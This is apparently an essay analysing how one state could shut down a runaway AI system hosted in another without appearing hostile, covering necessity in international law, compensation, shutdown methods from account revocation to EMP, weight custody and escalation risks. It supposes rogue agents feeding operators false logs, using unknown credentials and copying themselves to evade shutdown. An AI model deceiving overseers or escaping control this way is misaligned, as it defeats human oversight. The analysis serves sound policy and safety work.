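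Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, suggests that a state could show it had run out of alternatives by writing an emergency plan in advance and following it from the least intrusive step to the most intrusive. The state would first disconnect and repair its own networks, then normally notify the host, and interfere abroad only if those steps failed. It could skip the notice if there were strong signs that a warning would be useless or make things worse. A state that could show it had followed such a plan would deserve the benefit of the doubt, even if investigators later found a less intrusive remedy. The host could use the same record to judge the operation's purpose if it could confirm that the plan existed before the crisis.

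Article 25 also protects the host's essential interests. If the army's 2,000 chips help to detect incoming missiles, the plea of necessity could fail if the acting state switches them off. Arimatsu and Schmitt treat this as a firm limit that applies even when the acting state faces a much greater danger. The International Law Commission's commentary seems closer to weighing the two states' interests against each other, and Schaller finds little state practice to support the condition. An acting state that wants to look restrained should assume that the strict reading applies.

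Finally, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the emergency. This could exclude the state best placed to act, since the developer's home government may know the most about a runaway system but may also have let the developer test it carelessly. The Tallinn experts thought that merely failing to secure one's own networks would not bar the plea. Lahmann thinks it would if the neglect was complete and caused the danger. A state that contributed less to the emergency could carry out the shutdown instead if the system threatened it too. It is also unsettled whether a state that faces no danger itself may help one that does.

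### Which ground suits a host that is also a victim?

| Legal ground | Allegation against the host | Is force allowed? | When the excuse ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | It broke international law | No | When the host complies |
| Self-defence | It launched an armed attack, or could not or would not stop one from its territory | Yes, within limits | When defence is no longer needed |
| Necessity | None | Disputed | When the peril is over |

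If the runaway system has broken into a company in the host state and taken over its chips, the host is a victim too. Accusing it of a breach would be false and insulting, and its government would have to answer publicly while its engineers were trying to understand the outage. By pleading necessity, the acting state can describe both countries as threatened by the same system. Necessity also limits how long the operation can last. Under Article 27, the acting state's ordinary duties resume as soon as the peril no longer prevents it from meeting them, so it can't keep the chips off to win a concession or punish anyone.

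Pleading necessity is easier for the host state to accept than an accusation that it broke the law, but a proud government may still resent it. To show that it had no other option, the acting state has to explain why the host could not have dealt with the problem in time. The explanation should stick to facts about the machine, such as how fast it was spreading, and leave out opinions about the host's competence.

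The plea also has a bad history. Germany used it to justify occupying Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, and during the drafting of the Articles one government warned of "very serious abuse". A letter pleading necessity proves little on its own, because a hostile state could send the same letter. It could persuade the host if it matches what the host's engineers find. If the letter claims that the peril comes from 3,000 chips but the engineers find that the army's 2,000 are off as well, the acting state would have to explain why.

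One encouraging precedent dates from 1967, when the Liberian oil tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground in international waters off Cornwall and its oil threatened the English coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It did not accuse anyone of an attack, and no one protested. The comparison is imperfect because the ship lay outside any state's territory and everyone could see the oil, whereas a state hosting a runaway AI system would have to take the danger partly on trust.

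The acting state should give one legal ground in its first message to the host, and change it only if the host's conduct changes. Lawyers often plead several grounds in case one fails, which may be sensible in court. But a letter that pleads necessity "and, in the alternative, self-defence" still alleges an armed attack, which would ruin the signal of non-hostile intent.

### How far do governments accept this?

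France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland all stated between 2019 and 2022 that the plea of necessity can apply to cyber emergencies. Norway came closest to the situation here. It said that an injured state may, under certain conditions, disrupt a hostile operation that runs on infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. These are statements of principle, and as of 2017 Schaller knew of no case in which a state had invoked the plea over a cyber incident.

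Schaller mainly criticizes Rule 26 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on necessity. Article 25 forbids the plea and then allows exceptions, while Rule 26 is worded as a permission. Rule 26 also leaves two conditions to its commentary: that the state respects the other state's essential interests, and that it did not contribute to the situation. Schaller accepts that the substance is much the same, but fears that governments will use the plea too freely and that host states will misread their actions. (Schmitt, who with Arimatsu defends the plea as useful, was the manual's general editor.) The manual's experts disagreed over whether necessity can ever justify force. Schaller thinks it cannot, and a state that wants to appear non-hostile has no reason to use force on that basis.

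Schaller proposes a special agreement modelled on the 1969 convention that followed the Torrey Canyon disaster. That convention requires a state that intervenes against an oil spill to consult the other affected states, notify them of its measures and keep those measures proportionate. It also provides for compensation. An equivalent agreement for runaway AI would give a host a list of steps to look for.

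Practice in 2026 has been moving towards more intrusion. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, an American presidential memorandum in August ordered a programme under which private companies will conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under government control. It rules out operations likely to kill or seriously injure people or to reach the threshold of force. A group counts as a permitted target if intelligence agencies cannot clearly connect it to a foreign government. The United States seems comfortable acting on foreign networks without accusing the state that hosts them. Host states would now hear the claim "our target was not your government" after many operations unrelated to a runaway AI system, which makes the claim more familiar and perhaps less informative.

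### Paying for the damage

A state that breaks international law without an excuse owes full reparation, which means undoing all the consequences as far as it can. If a state successfully pleads necessity, its act is not wrongful, but Article 27 leaves open whether it should still pay for material losses. The International Law Commission recognised that without this possibility a state could shift the burden of protecting itself onto an innocent neighbour. When Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube, it accepted that it would owe compensation even if the plea succeeded, but the plea failed.

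This is useful to an acting state because it can offer money from the first hour without admitting to an attack. How much the host can infer from the offer depends on what it would cost the acting state. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip rents for $3 an hour. Six hours of lost rent would be $54,000 for 3,000 chips and $360,000 for the whole site. If the 3,000 chips stayed off for 90 days, the lost rent would be about $19 million. A rival that wanted to delay the host's best AI model by three months would gladly pay that, so a promise to cover ordinary losses does little to help the host tell a sincere state from such a rival.

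The acting state could signal more strongly that the shutdown is temporary by offering payments that rise steeply over time. It could offer the normal rent of $216,000 for the first full day and double the daily payment each day after that, which would bring the total for two weeks to about $3.5 billion. Like the deposit with a neutral bank, this offer would cost a state little if it reconnected the chips the same evening and a ruinous amount if it kept them off. Article 27 covers only actual losses, so the state would have to commit voluntarily to paying anything beyond them.

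A sincere state, however, might find the runaway system still active on the second day and face the same rising price for finishing the shutdown. It could ask for the price to stop rising whenever the host's engineers confirmed that the danger remained, but the host would then earn more by refusing to confirm it.

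## Can the shutdown be made reversible, and could the host tell?

An acting state that offers to pay more for every extra day of outage should be able to end the outage. Whether it can depends mostly on how it stopped the AI system. Cancelling an account and bombing the building might both stop the system on the 3,000 chips, but the operator could restore the account within an hour and might never recover from the bombing.

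The options in between target different levels, from the accounts and network links that let a system act to the power supply and chips that keep it running. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji set them out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026), a November review for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They point out that measures at each level can be narrow or broad. A network measure can block one address or thousands, and a hardware measure can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

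The table applies the main options to the 20,000-chip site. The restoration times are rough estimates and assume that nothing goes wrong.

| Method | What stops | Losses | Who can restore service | Time to restore | Host's view in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking accounts | Whatever the system does through accounts that somebody knows about | Unsaved work | Cloud provider or operator | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing |
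| Isolating one customer's machines | The system's contact with other machines, though its programs may keep running | Little, unless the operator also pauses the machines | Operator | Minutes to hours | One customer offline, the rest of the building normal |
| Cutting network links | All traffic in and out of the site, including the army's | Transactions in progress | Operator and network companies | Hours | A silent site whose machines are still on |
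| Cutting power | Everything, once batteries and generators are off too | The contents of working memory, and some machines that fail to restart | Operator and power company | Hours to days | A dark building, perhaps in a dark neighbourhood |
| Disabling chips | The chosen chips | Nothing if the lock opens, the chips if it doesn't | Whoever holds the key | Minutes with the key, months without | Machines that have power but will not compute |
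| Destroying equipment | Everything in the damaged area | The machines, and any data with no copy elsewhere | Nobody, until the owner rebuilds | Months, or never | Fire and rubble |

Revoking accounts is the gentlest option, but a runaway system can survive it fairly easily. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, an October white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. Cutting the site's network links has a similar weakness, because the links belong to many private companies and a single overlooked one is enough to keep the system connected.

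Isolating the right machines looks like the best choice for the example site, provided somebody knows which ones they are. It also preserves the evidence, because the operator can cut off the 3,000 chips without erasing what is on them.

Disabling chips would be the narrowest measure. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested one version to Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* Each data centre chip would need a "keep-alive" message every minute and would stop without it. If the acting state sent those messages, it could stop and restart the 3,000 chips without entering the building. It would also have the same power over the host's other chips at all times, which would worry any government.

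For now this is mostly hypothetical. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates controls built into chips as low in readiness, its grade for technology that lacks even a working prototype. But it finds no technological hurdle to restrictions applied by the data centre itself.

### Cutting the power may not stop the AI

Cutting off grid power, which is what people usually mean by "pulling the plug", may not shut down a data centre, because data centres have batteries and generators. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave, leaving more grid power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after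 they lost their grid connection.

An acting state that cut off the local grid might therefore black out the homes and hospitals around the site while the runaway system ran on diesel. For the host, this would be about the worst possible start, because it would look like an attack on civilians with no visible connection to AI. Stopping the generators as well would require someone with control inside the building, who could just as easily disconnect only the 94 cabinets.

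Colgan and colleagues put grid disconnection last in a sequence of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. They think it makes most sense for a moderately dangerous system running on hardware in a known location. In their example, a mid-sized company adapts an advanced model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version, and the company notices nothing because the agent feeds it false logs.

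False logs would make an acting state much harder to believe. Suppose it calls the host's foreign ministry about the 3,000 chips. The ministry calls the operator, who checks the screens and truthfully reports that everything looked normal until foreigners cut the machines off. Within the first hour, the host's most trusted witness would be contradicting the acting state. The state's message would be more credible if it warned that the logs would falsely show nothing wrong and explained how the operator could check the machines without them, instead of only describing the danger.

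Even a willing government may be slow to shut a system down. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to a runaway system in their own country. If the companies involved won't act, the realistic route is through the courts. Electricity rules weren't written for urgent disconnections of this kind, and the system might copy itself elsewhere before a judge's order took effect, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). Colgan and colleagues cover only American law, but other countries may well have the same gap, so a host ministry could agree to a shutdown and then discover that it has no power to order one.

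### Who should throw the switch?

A willing, prepared operator can stop a model quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system covers the models running on OpenAI's research machines, and their output also stops if the system fails.

The operator has advantages besides speed. Its staff know who rents each cabinet and in what order to restart the machines, and they can save other customers' work before disconnecting anything. Feldgoise and colleagues write that anyone ordering a shutdown has to establish where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive mechanism for stopping it, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. A foreign state would know less than the operator about each of these, and would be tempted to compensate by switching off more.

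If an operator carries out the shutdown, the host can also question its staff afterwards, since they live in the host country. The operator's records will show which machines the staff disconnected and when, unless the AI has rewritten those records. After a shutdown from outside, the host has only the outage itself and a foreign government's account of it as evidence.

A middle course is for the acting state to give orders to one of its own companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48% of them when weighted by investment, and 56% of those said to involve AI. These figures are rough: they come from public sources up to the third quarter of 2024, and projects with no identifiable operator made up more than a third of the value. International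 law allows a state to claim jurisdiction over its own companies' conduct abroad, so the United States could often order an American operator to disconnect 3,000 chips in another country.

Because the operator would carry out such an order, the outage would probably be narrow and easy to reverse, but it would serve a foreign government's purposes. The host would learn that another government can have computers on its soil switched off, and might respond by replacing the operator or arresting its local managers. Richardson and colleagues warn that building data centres at home does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreigners run them. A shutdown ordered this way would confirm that for other governments with the same concern. The acting state would do better to have the operator notify the host's authorities at the moment of the shutdown and let them decide when to reconnect.

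### Reversible in design, reversible in fact

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million machines had failed, according to Microsoft's estimate. The hardware was undamaged, and the fix was to delete one file. But many of the machines crashed every time they started, before they could receive the fix over the network. Somebody had to go to each of these, start it in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key. CrowdStrike took ten days to get about 99% of the affected software running again.

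The update was designed to be reversible, since CrowdStrike could withdraw it, but the crash left millions of machines unable to receive the correction.

An emergency shutdown could go wrong in the same way. At eight chips to a server, the 3,000 chips sit in 375 servers. If each server needs 15 minutes of attention and ten technicians are available, restarting them all will take over nine hours, so a shutdown that the acting state had announced as lasting six hours will run well past its deadline. If the whole site went down, restarting its 2,500 servers would take more than two and a half days. The host could not tell from the delay alone whether the acting state had broken its promise or the restart had taken longer than planned.

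Most of the protection comes from routine engineering. The acting state can leave intact the separate network that operators use to manage machines remotely. It can test the disconnection and restart on a few servers before touching the rest. It should also quote a restoration time that allows for repairs by hand, even if a longer outage sounds worse in the first telephone call.

Physical damage is far harder to predict. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March, the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places water from the fire-fighting systems did further damage, according to Fortune (2026). Within days Amazon was reporting progress in the Emirates. By the end of April it expected the work to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. In September it gave up on part of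 the data. If Amazon could misjudge the repairs to its own machines so badly, an attacker can only guess that the damage from a "limited" strike is repairable. Some files may be unrecoverable in any case, as when a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed files that had no other copy.

### What the host can tell in the first hour

A customer whose service has stopped responding sees much the same thing whether somebody has revoked an account or a missile has hit the building. For the first 24 hours of the Gulf outage, Amazon said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to EnterpriseAM, a business news site that lost its own service in the strikes. Staff inside the building can see at once whether the machines have power and whether anything is burning, so the host could probably find out fastest by calling them.

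But even the night shift can't see whether a machine that has shut down will start again. The earlier calculation gave reversible disconnection a likelihood ratio of 2, which raised the host's belief in a benign purpose from 10% to 18%. It assumed the host could recognise reversibility, but in the first hour the host can see only that nothing looks broken. Suppose half of the operations that do lasting damage hide it for that long. The host would then see an apparently harmless outage in 95% of safety operations (the 90% that are reversible and half of the rest) and in 72.5% of attacks (the 45% that are reversible and half of the rest). The likelihood ratio would fall to 1.3, and the host's belief would rise only from 10% to 13%.

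A restart would recover some of the difference. The host's engineers could pick ten of the 94 cabinets at random and start them with the network and storage disconnected, so that the runaway system can't resume. If somebody had damaged a fifth of the cabinets, there would be only about a 9% chance that all ten worked. The engineers have to choose the cabinets themselves, since a saboteur would pick ones that still work. They would learn little about subtler tampering from this test, but the host can have the result the same morning, long before the outage's end date.

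### Serbia's temporary blackouts

During its 1999 bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO deliberately tried to cause a temporary, nationwide power outage. On the night of May 2, its aircraft dropped graphite bombs, which scatter fine conductive filaments that short-circuit electrical equipment but leave most of it intact. Human Rights Watch's *Select Chronology of NATO Attacks, March 24-May 7, 1999* records that NATO attacked five substations, blacking out 70% of homes in Serbia for about seven hours, and that power to civilian areas remained intermittent until May 4. The Los Angeles Times' *Lack of Water, Power Disrupt Life in Belgrade* later put the blackout at about 16 hours. Either duration is short for an attack on most of a country's grid.

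The attack was very weak evidence of restraint. A NATO official presented it as a demonstration of the alliance's ability, according to a news summary by OHR (1999), the international office that oversees Bosnia's peace agreement. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said that the alliance had its "finger on the light switch" and could turn the power off whenever it wanted.

NATO attacked the grid again on May 7 and blacked out Belgrade. A week later, graphite bombs hit two power plants, according to the City of Belgrade's *NATO Aggression, 1999*. In late May, NATO switched to high explosives, whose damage could take weeks to repair. More than two thirds of Serbia had almost no electricity for days, and Belgrade's city government used street-cleaning trucks to deliver water because the pumps had stopped.

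The outage was useful as pressure partly because it was temporary. NATO could not have threatened a power station it had already destroyed, but the owner of a working one still had something to lose, and the first blackout had shown how easily NATO could shut it down.

The comparison with an emergency shutdown is limited because NATO was openly at war with Yugoslavia and wanted its government to give in, so the blackout was clearly hostile. But a defence ministry that knows this history could reasonably suspect that a brief outage is a threat to cause another, and that heavier weapons might follow within weeks. An acting state can weaken the first suspicion by asking for nothing. If it makes reconnection conditional on a concession, even a reasonable one such as better safety rules for AI companies, the shutdown becomes a form of coercion, as the graphite bombing was.

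### The AI may come back with the service

Making the shutdown reversible helps the customers, but it could also help the runaway system. Data centre software often restarts interrupted jobs automatically, so an operator who restores the 3,000 chips to exactly their previous state may restart the system that the acting state wanted to stop.

The operator can avoid this problem by restoring the service without the runaway workload. It would first save a copy of the runaway system's files, then erase the 375 servers, reinstall their ordinary software from clean copies and return them to the companies that rent them. Those companies would lose any work stored only on those servers, and the acting state should offer to pay for it. This still fits the legal preference for measures that let normal obligations resume, because the host gets its computing back.

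Destroying the machines would usually be no safer than isolating them, even if the AI is the main concern. Isolating the servers is enough if the system has not copied itself to another site, and if it has, destroying them leaves the copies running. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting power is also unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

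Destroying the chips adds safety mainly when somebody would deliberately switch the system back on. That is a real possibility, because the operator is losing money and the model may be the host's best. But running a model takes far less computing than training it, so anybody who still has the files could start it at a smaller site elsewhere. Bombing the chips would delay a restart, but the acting state could no longer claim to have acted with restraint.

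### Who keeps the files?

The files that matter most are the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a one-terabyte drive that a technician could carry out in a pocket. Barnett and colleagues warn that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very hard once its weights reach malicious actors or the public. The host might suspect that the acting state staged the emergency to steal the weights, and the acting state might fear that the host will study them and run the system again.

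Deleting every copy of the system would settle both worries, but it would also destroy the best evidence that the emergency was real. The host's engineers could never examine the system, so they would have to rely on a foreign government's account of what it was doing. The company that built the system would also lose its property.

A sealed copy is a reasonable compromise. The operator encrypts the files and splits the key so that nobody can open them without both governments' parts. The drives stay in a vault in the host state. Each government also keeps a cryptographic hash of the encrypted files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. If the governments later agree to investigate, they can open the copy on an isolated machine and confirm that it is the one they sealed.

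The seal has no effect on copies made before it was applied, and either side might have made one. This is a reason to seal the files early, have the operator's staff do the copying, and keep the acting state's technicians away from the drives. It also strengthens the case for disconnecting the machines but leaving them running, since nobody then has to handle the files in the first confused hour.

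### Retained access looks like a threat

The acting state will want to be able to act again if the system reappears. To the host, this means that a foreign state can still turn off its chips. Once the chips are back, the host may reasonably ask what it has to do to keep them. If the answer depends on the acting state's opinion of the host's behaviour, the shutdown has not really been reversed.

The simplest answer is to let the host control restoration. Its engineers would decide when to reconnect the machines, and they would change every password and access key and remove any equipment the acting state had brought in. The acting state would keep the right to send warnings. Giving up control of the machines should also be a fairly good signal of limited intent, since a blackmailer would lose its leverage, while a sincere state would lose only a convenient way to repeat the shutdown quickly.

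A host under pressure from an angry operator might reconnect too soon, or might not believe in the danger. One way to limit this risk is to set different terms for restoring different things. The host alone could decide whether to restore the 17,000 chips that never ran the system, if the shutdown affected them, and the 3,000 that did, once the operator had erased them. Only releasing the sealed model would need both governments' agreement, and since no customer depends on it, a long disagreement would do little harm.

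The host can't be sure that no hidden way back in remains, however carefully its engineers look. Replacing the 375 servers would give it more confidence, and an acting state that seriously wanted to reassure the host might offer to pay for the new ones, though the host should choose the supplier. The disconnection would then no longer be reversible without new equipment, but that would be the host's choice.

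### Measures too broad to be limited

All of this assumes that the system is on machines that someone can find. If it has spread around the world, the remaining options are much cruder. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three of them for use against an AI that threatens the survival of governments or humanity. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. Vermeer looked for measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect, and found none likely to be reliable.

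One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. The effect on the AI is very uncertain, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding, like many data centres, would cut the field inside to about a tenth. Power lines are much more exposed. The pulse might therefore leave the AI's chips working but ruin the electricity supply that people need to survive and fight back.

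No design could make a shutdown by electromagnetic pulse look limited. Vermeer writes that without prior communication between governments and some credible signal of intent, it would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" and invite a nuclear response. The host state would have minutes to interpret the launch. The attacker also couldn't keep a promise to spare the army's computers, because the pulse would affect military and company chips alike.

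Shutting down the global internet involves no explosions, and engineers could in principle reverse it. It would mean disrupting the systems that direct traffic and translate site names into addresses, or physically disconnecting major links. Vermeer doubts that it would fully work, because the internet has so many alternative routes, and expects it to severely disrupt essential services everywhere. It would also damage the channels that the acting state would use to explain itself and that engineers would use to coordinate the repair.

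The third option is to release other AI programs against the runaway one, including "hunter/killer" agents that would track it down and disrupt it. This option is speculative, though it sounds more precise, and Vermeer warns that people could lose control of these programs too. Vermeer told Hall that a cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial" at a local level, where someone can unplug a cable. A hunter program could not be stopped that way, and the acting state might be unable to call it back. A host that found one would see foreign software moving between its computers without permission, and would describe the runaway AI the same way.

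## Can military and government computing be spared, and would that reassure?

A shutdown much narrower than an electromagnetic pulse could leave the host army's chips running. An officer can check within minutes whether all 2,000 chips still work, without having to trust the operator or the acting state.

News that military and government chips had been spared ought to be reassuring, since an attacker would usually want them off. American war plans now centre on cutting an adversary's leaders off from their forces, according to *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, by Panda and James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment. Acton notes in *For Better or for Worse* (2019) that China and Russia are also developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on command and communication systems. The earlier calculation assumed that only one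 attacker in five would spare the army, mainly because of plans like these. India used the same reasoning in May 2025, when it said that its strikes on Pakistan had avoided military sites.

A computer that keeps running may still have been tampered with, though. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) cites the Stuxnet virus, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while the monitoring equipment gave falsely reassuring readings.

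### What the tenants share

Military computing is simple to spare if it has its own building. But many armed forces and ministries also rent computing from the same companies that civilians use, and *Life or Death* (2026), a video by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains how this sharing makes both civilians and militaries more vulnerable.

In the example, the public sector uses 6,000 of the 20,000 chips, or 30%. Whether those chips keep working depends on how much equipment they share with the 3,000 chips that the acting state wants to stop. The runaway system uses 375 servers, and each cabinet holds four. Even if those servers were packed into as few cabinets as possible, they would fill 93 and take up three of the four places in another, where the fourth server would be doing somebody else's work.

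The operator may not keep its customers in separate cabinets. Suppose it assigns servers to customers at random. Each public-sector server then shares a cabinet with three others, each with a 15% chance of running the runaway system. The chance that none of the three is running it is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%. If the acting state cut power to every cabinet containing the system, it would switch off the other 39% of the public sector's chips, or about 2,300, including some 770 of the army's.

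| Where the acting state makes the cut | What customers share at that point | Public-sector chips still working, of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accounts | Only the provider's login service | 6,000 |
| The 375 servers | Nothing, if each has its own switch | 6,000 |
| Whole cabinets, with customers kept apart | Perhaps one cabinet | About 6,000 |
| Whole cabinets, with customers mixed at random | Power to each cabinet | About 3,700 |
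| The site's network links | Every cable out of the building | 6,000, but cut off from the outside |
| The site's cooling | Pumps and chilled water | None, once the chips overheat |
| The site's power | Everything | None |

The acting state can therefore spare the public sector if it shuts down individual accounts, single servers or properly separated cabinets, but it needs the operator's records for any of these. Cutting network links leaves the machines on, but a warning computer is useless without radar data. AI cabinets produce so much heat that they need liquid cooling, and the same pump may serve several customers, so stopping it could also affect public-sector machines.

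Even the account-level cut would lock out the ministries if the runaway system had taken over the provider's own login service and had to be stopped there.

Some well-meant operations will therefore switch off army chips by accident. Suppose this happens in a quarter of the operations meant to spare them, whether the purpose was safety or attack. The host would then find the army's chips running in 60% of safety operations and 15% of attacks. The likelihood ratio is still 4, so working chips are as reassuring as before, though the host sees them less often. Disabled chips become somewhat weaker evidence of an attack, but probably not by enough to reassure military commanders much. They appear in 40% of safety operations and 85% of attacks, which would lower the host's belief in a benign purpose from 10% to 5%, compared with under 3% using the earlier figures.

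### The fire in Daejeon

On September 26, 2025, a lithium battery exploded during maintenance at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon. The fire directly damaged 96 of the centre's 647 government computer systems, and officials shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. The damaged systems were about 15% of the total, the same as the runaway system's share of the chips in the example. Before restarting the machines, engineers had to clear away 384 ruined backup batteries and get the air conditioning working.

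Recovery was slow. The government said at first that restoring the 96 damaged systems might take up to a month (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). By October 2, nearly a week after the fire, it had restored only 110 systems in total (Asia Business Daily, *We Will Accelerate Recovery*), so at least 441 systems that the fire had not directly damaged were still off. After three weeks, about half were back. On October 24, four weeks after the fire, 481 of 709 were working, and six of the 40 systems in the most important grade were still down (Asia Business Daily, *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%*).

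Only 4.3% of these systems had a standby server ready to take over at once, and none of the 96 did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. A state carrying out a shutdown can't assume that a ministry will be able to switch to a backup.

A disconnection leaves no soot or burnt batteries, so restarting should be much quicker than it was in Daejeon. The precautionary shutdown is more worrying, because an operator who learns that a runaway AI is loose on 3,000 chips may well switch off the other 17,000 too, including the army's. The army would then be offline even though the acting state had carried out a narrow operation. To prevent this, the acting state should tell the operator which machines it believes are clean at the same time as it says which are not.

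### How an outage can look like a first strike

The danger is greatest if any of the army's chips help to detect incoming missiles or carry orders to the forces that would respond. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton argued that conventional weapons increasingly threaten command and warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap known as "entanglement".

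In this argument, one state in a conventional war attacks a communications satellite to hamper the other side's tanks and aircraft. The satellite also carries messages to the other side's nuclear forces, so that side's leaders see part of their nuclear command system fail and can't tell that the attacker was aiming only at conventional forces. If they fear a strike on their nuclear weapons is coming, they may feel pressure to use the weapons before they lose them. More likely, they would issue threats or send mobile missiles out of their bases, which would alarm the attacker. Acton calls the original attack "incidental" because the damage to the nuclear system was a by-product.

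A state could react badly even if it didn't fear losing its whole arsenal. If the United States believed its early-warning system was under attack during a war with Russia, it might conclude that Russia was trying to blind American missile defences before a nuclear attack. American policy in 2018 explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

Making the shutdown reversible would not calm this fear. Acton doubts that any cyberattack could permanently shut down a nuclear command system, and thinks that at best it could be a "pause button" that delays a response. But an attacker planning a first strike would need only a short delay. Only leaving these systems on would reassure a government that suspects such a strike. A six-hour outage of its warning computers would be no better than a permanent one, and a promise to restore them would be worthless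 if missiles could land first.

Suspicious governments also tend to blame enemies for faults. Technicians whose equipment has failed have some incentive to call it a cyberattack, particularly if they would otherwise be reprimanded. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it discovered a break-in on its military networks and assumed that Iraq was responsible. The culprits were teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel. A host might make the same mistake with a runaway AI. If the AI has broken into an army network on its own, the host's officers may find the intrusion hours after a foreign state has admitted to switching off chips in the same building, and they would naturally suspect that state.

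It is unclear how far the argument applies to commercial clouds. Acton was writing about satellites, radars and military networks, and the networks that control nuclear weapons are probably among the most secure anywhere, so few of them are likely to run on rented chips. Supporting systems, such as those for intelligence analysis, are more likely to. Acton also observes that the American nuclear command system now relies more on dual-use equipment and keeps fewer spares to save money. A state that moved supporting systems to a shared cloud to save money would worsen its own entanglement. Most countries that might host a runaway AI have no nuclear weapons, though their allies may.

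Experts disagree about how vulnerable strategic command systems are to cyberattack. Three Russian specialists quoted by Acton thought their country's systems were too isolated for cyberattacks to reach, while another Russian scholar considered cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. The same three specialists still warn, in Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, that a local conflict could escalate unintentionally to nuclear war. They say officials underestimate this danger by assuming that any escalation would be deliberate. Such officials would also tend to mistake an accidental outage for a deliberate one.

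Several of Acton's recommendations suit a shutdown well. Any operation that might escalate should require approval from the senior officials who would have to manage the consequences, and the head of government should make the decision when it would affect nuclear command systems. Planners should offer at least one option that does not affect those systems. People who understand the foreign leadership should judge how it will react, because the technicians who plan the operation usually have no training in that. The most effective precaution, however, is for the host to keep warning and command workloads out of buildings that rent chips to AI companies.

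### A list that shows too much

To spare the army's chips, the acting state has to know which ones they are. If it tells the host's defence ministry that it has left cabinets 563 to 625 alone, it reveals that it knows which cabinets the army uses, and the ministry will want to know how it found out.

The operator might have supplied them, which would be innocent. The alternative is that the acting state has been spying on the army's network, perhaps for months. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article about crises between the United States and China, explains that the owner of a network often cannot tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. A state that finds such an intruder during a crisis may strike first. Even if the host believes the intruder was only spying, the intrusion is frightening because it proves that some of the host's defences have failed.

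A very precise exemption can therefore undo the reassurance it was meant to give. Suppose a list that precise is three times as common in attacks as in safety operations, because attackers have usually studied the army more closely. The likelihood ratio for sparing the army then falls from 4 to about 1.3. If a host had put the probability of a safety operation at 18% after seeing a reversible disconnection, sparing the army would raise it to only 23%, instead of 47%.

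One remedy is for the acting state to list only what it is switching off. It has to know where the runaway system is anyway, so a list of 94 cabinets reveals little about the army. But this doesn't prevent accidents, since the acting state may not realise that a listed cabinet also contains an army server.

The host could itself list the computers to exempt. That would settle where the information came from, but few defence ministries would give a foreign power a list of their most important computers. The ICRC met a similar objection when it proposed marking hospitals' computers. SecurityWeek reported that critics feared a mark would identify "soft targets" for attackers.

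But the host doesn't have to hand over the army's list. The acting state can send its 94 cabinet numbers to an officer whom the host has posted at the site, and the officer can check them against the list and tell the acting state only which two are on it. The acting state could try to learn the whole list by sending all 625 numbers, but the officer would notice. The operator could do the comparison faster, but if the acting state were the United States, a host might not trust an American company with the list.

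This works only if the host hears about the shutdown beforehand. Otherwise, someone at the site would already need to have the army's list. The list would also need to be correct, and a government may not know exactly which systems are in its own building. South Korean officials first counted 647 systems in Daejeon, but by the third week they had raised the count to 709.

### Somewhere for the AI to hide

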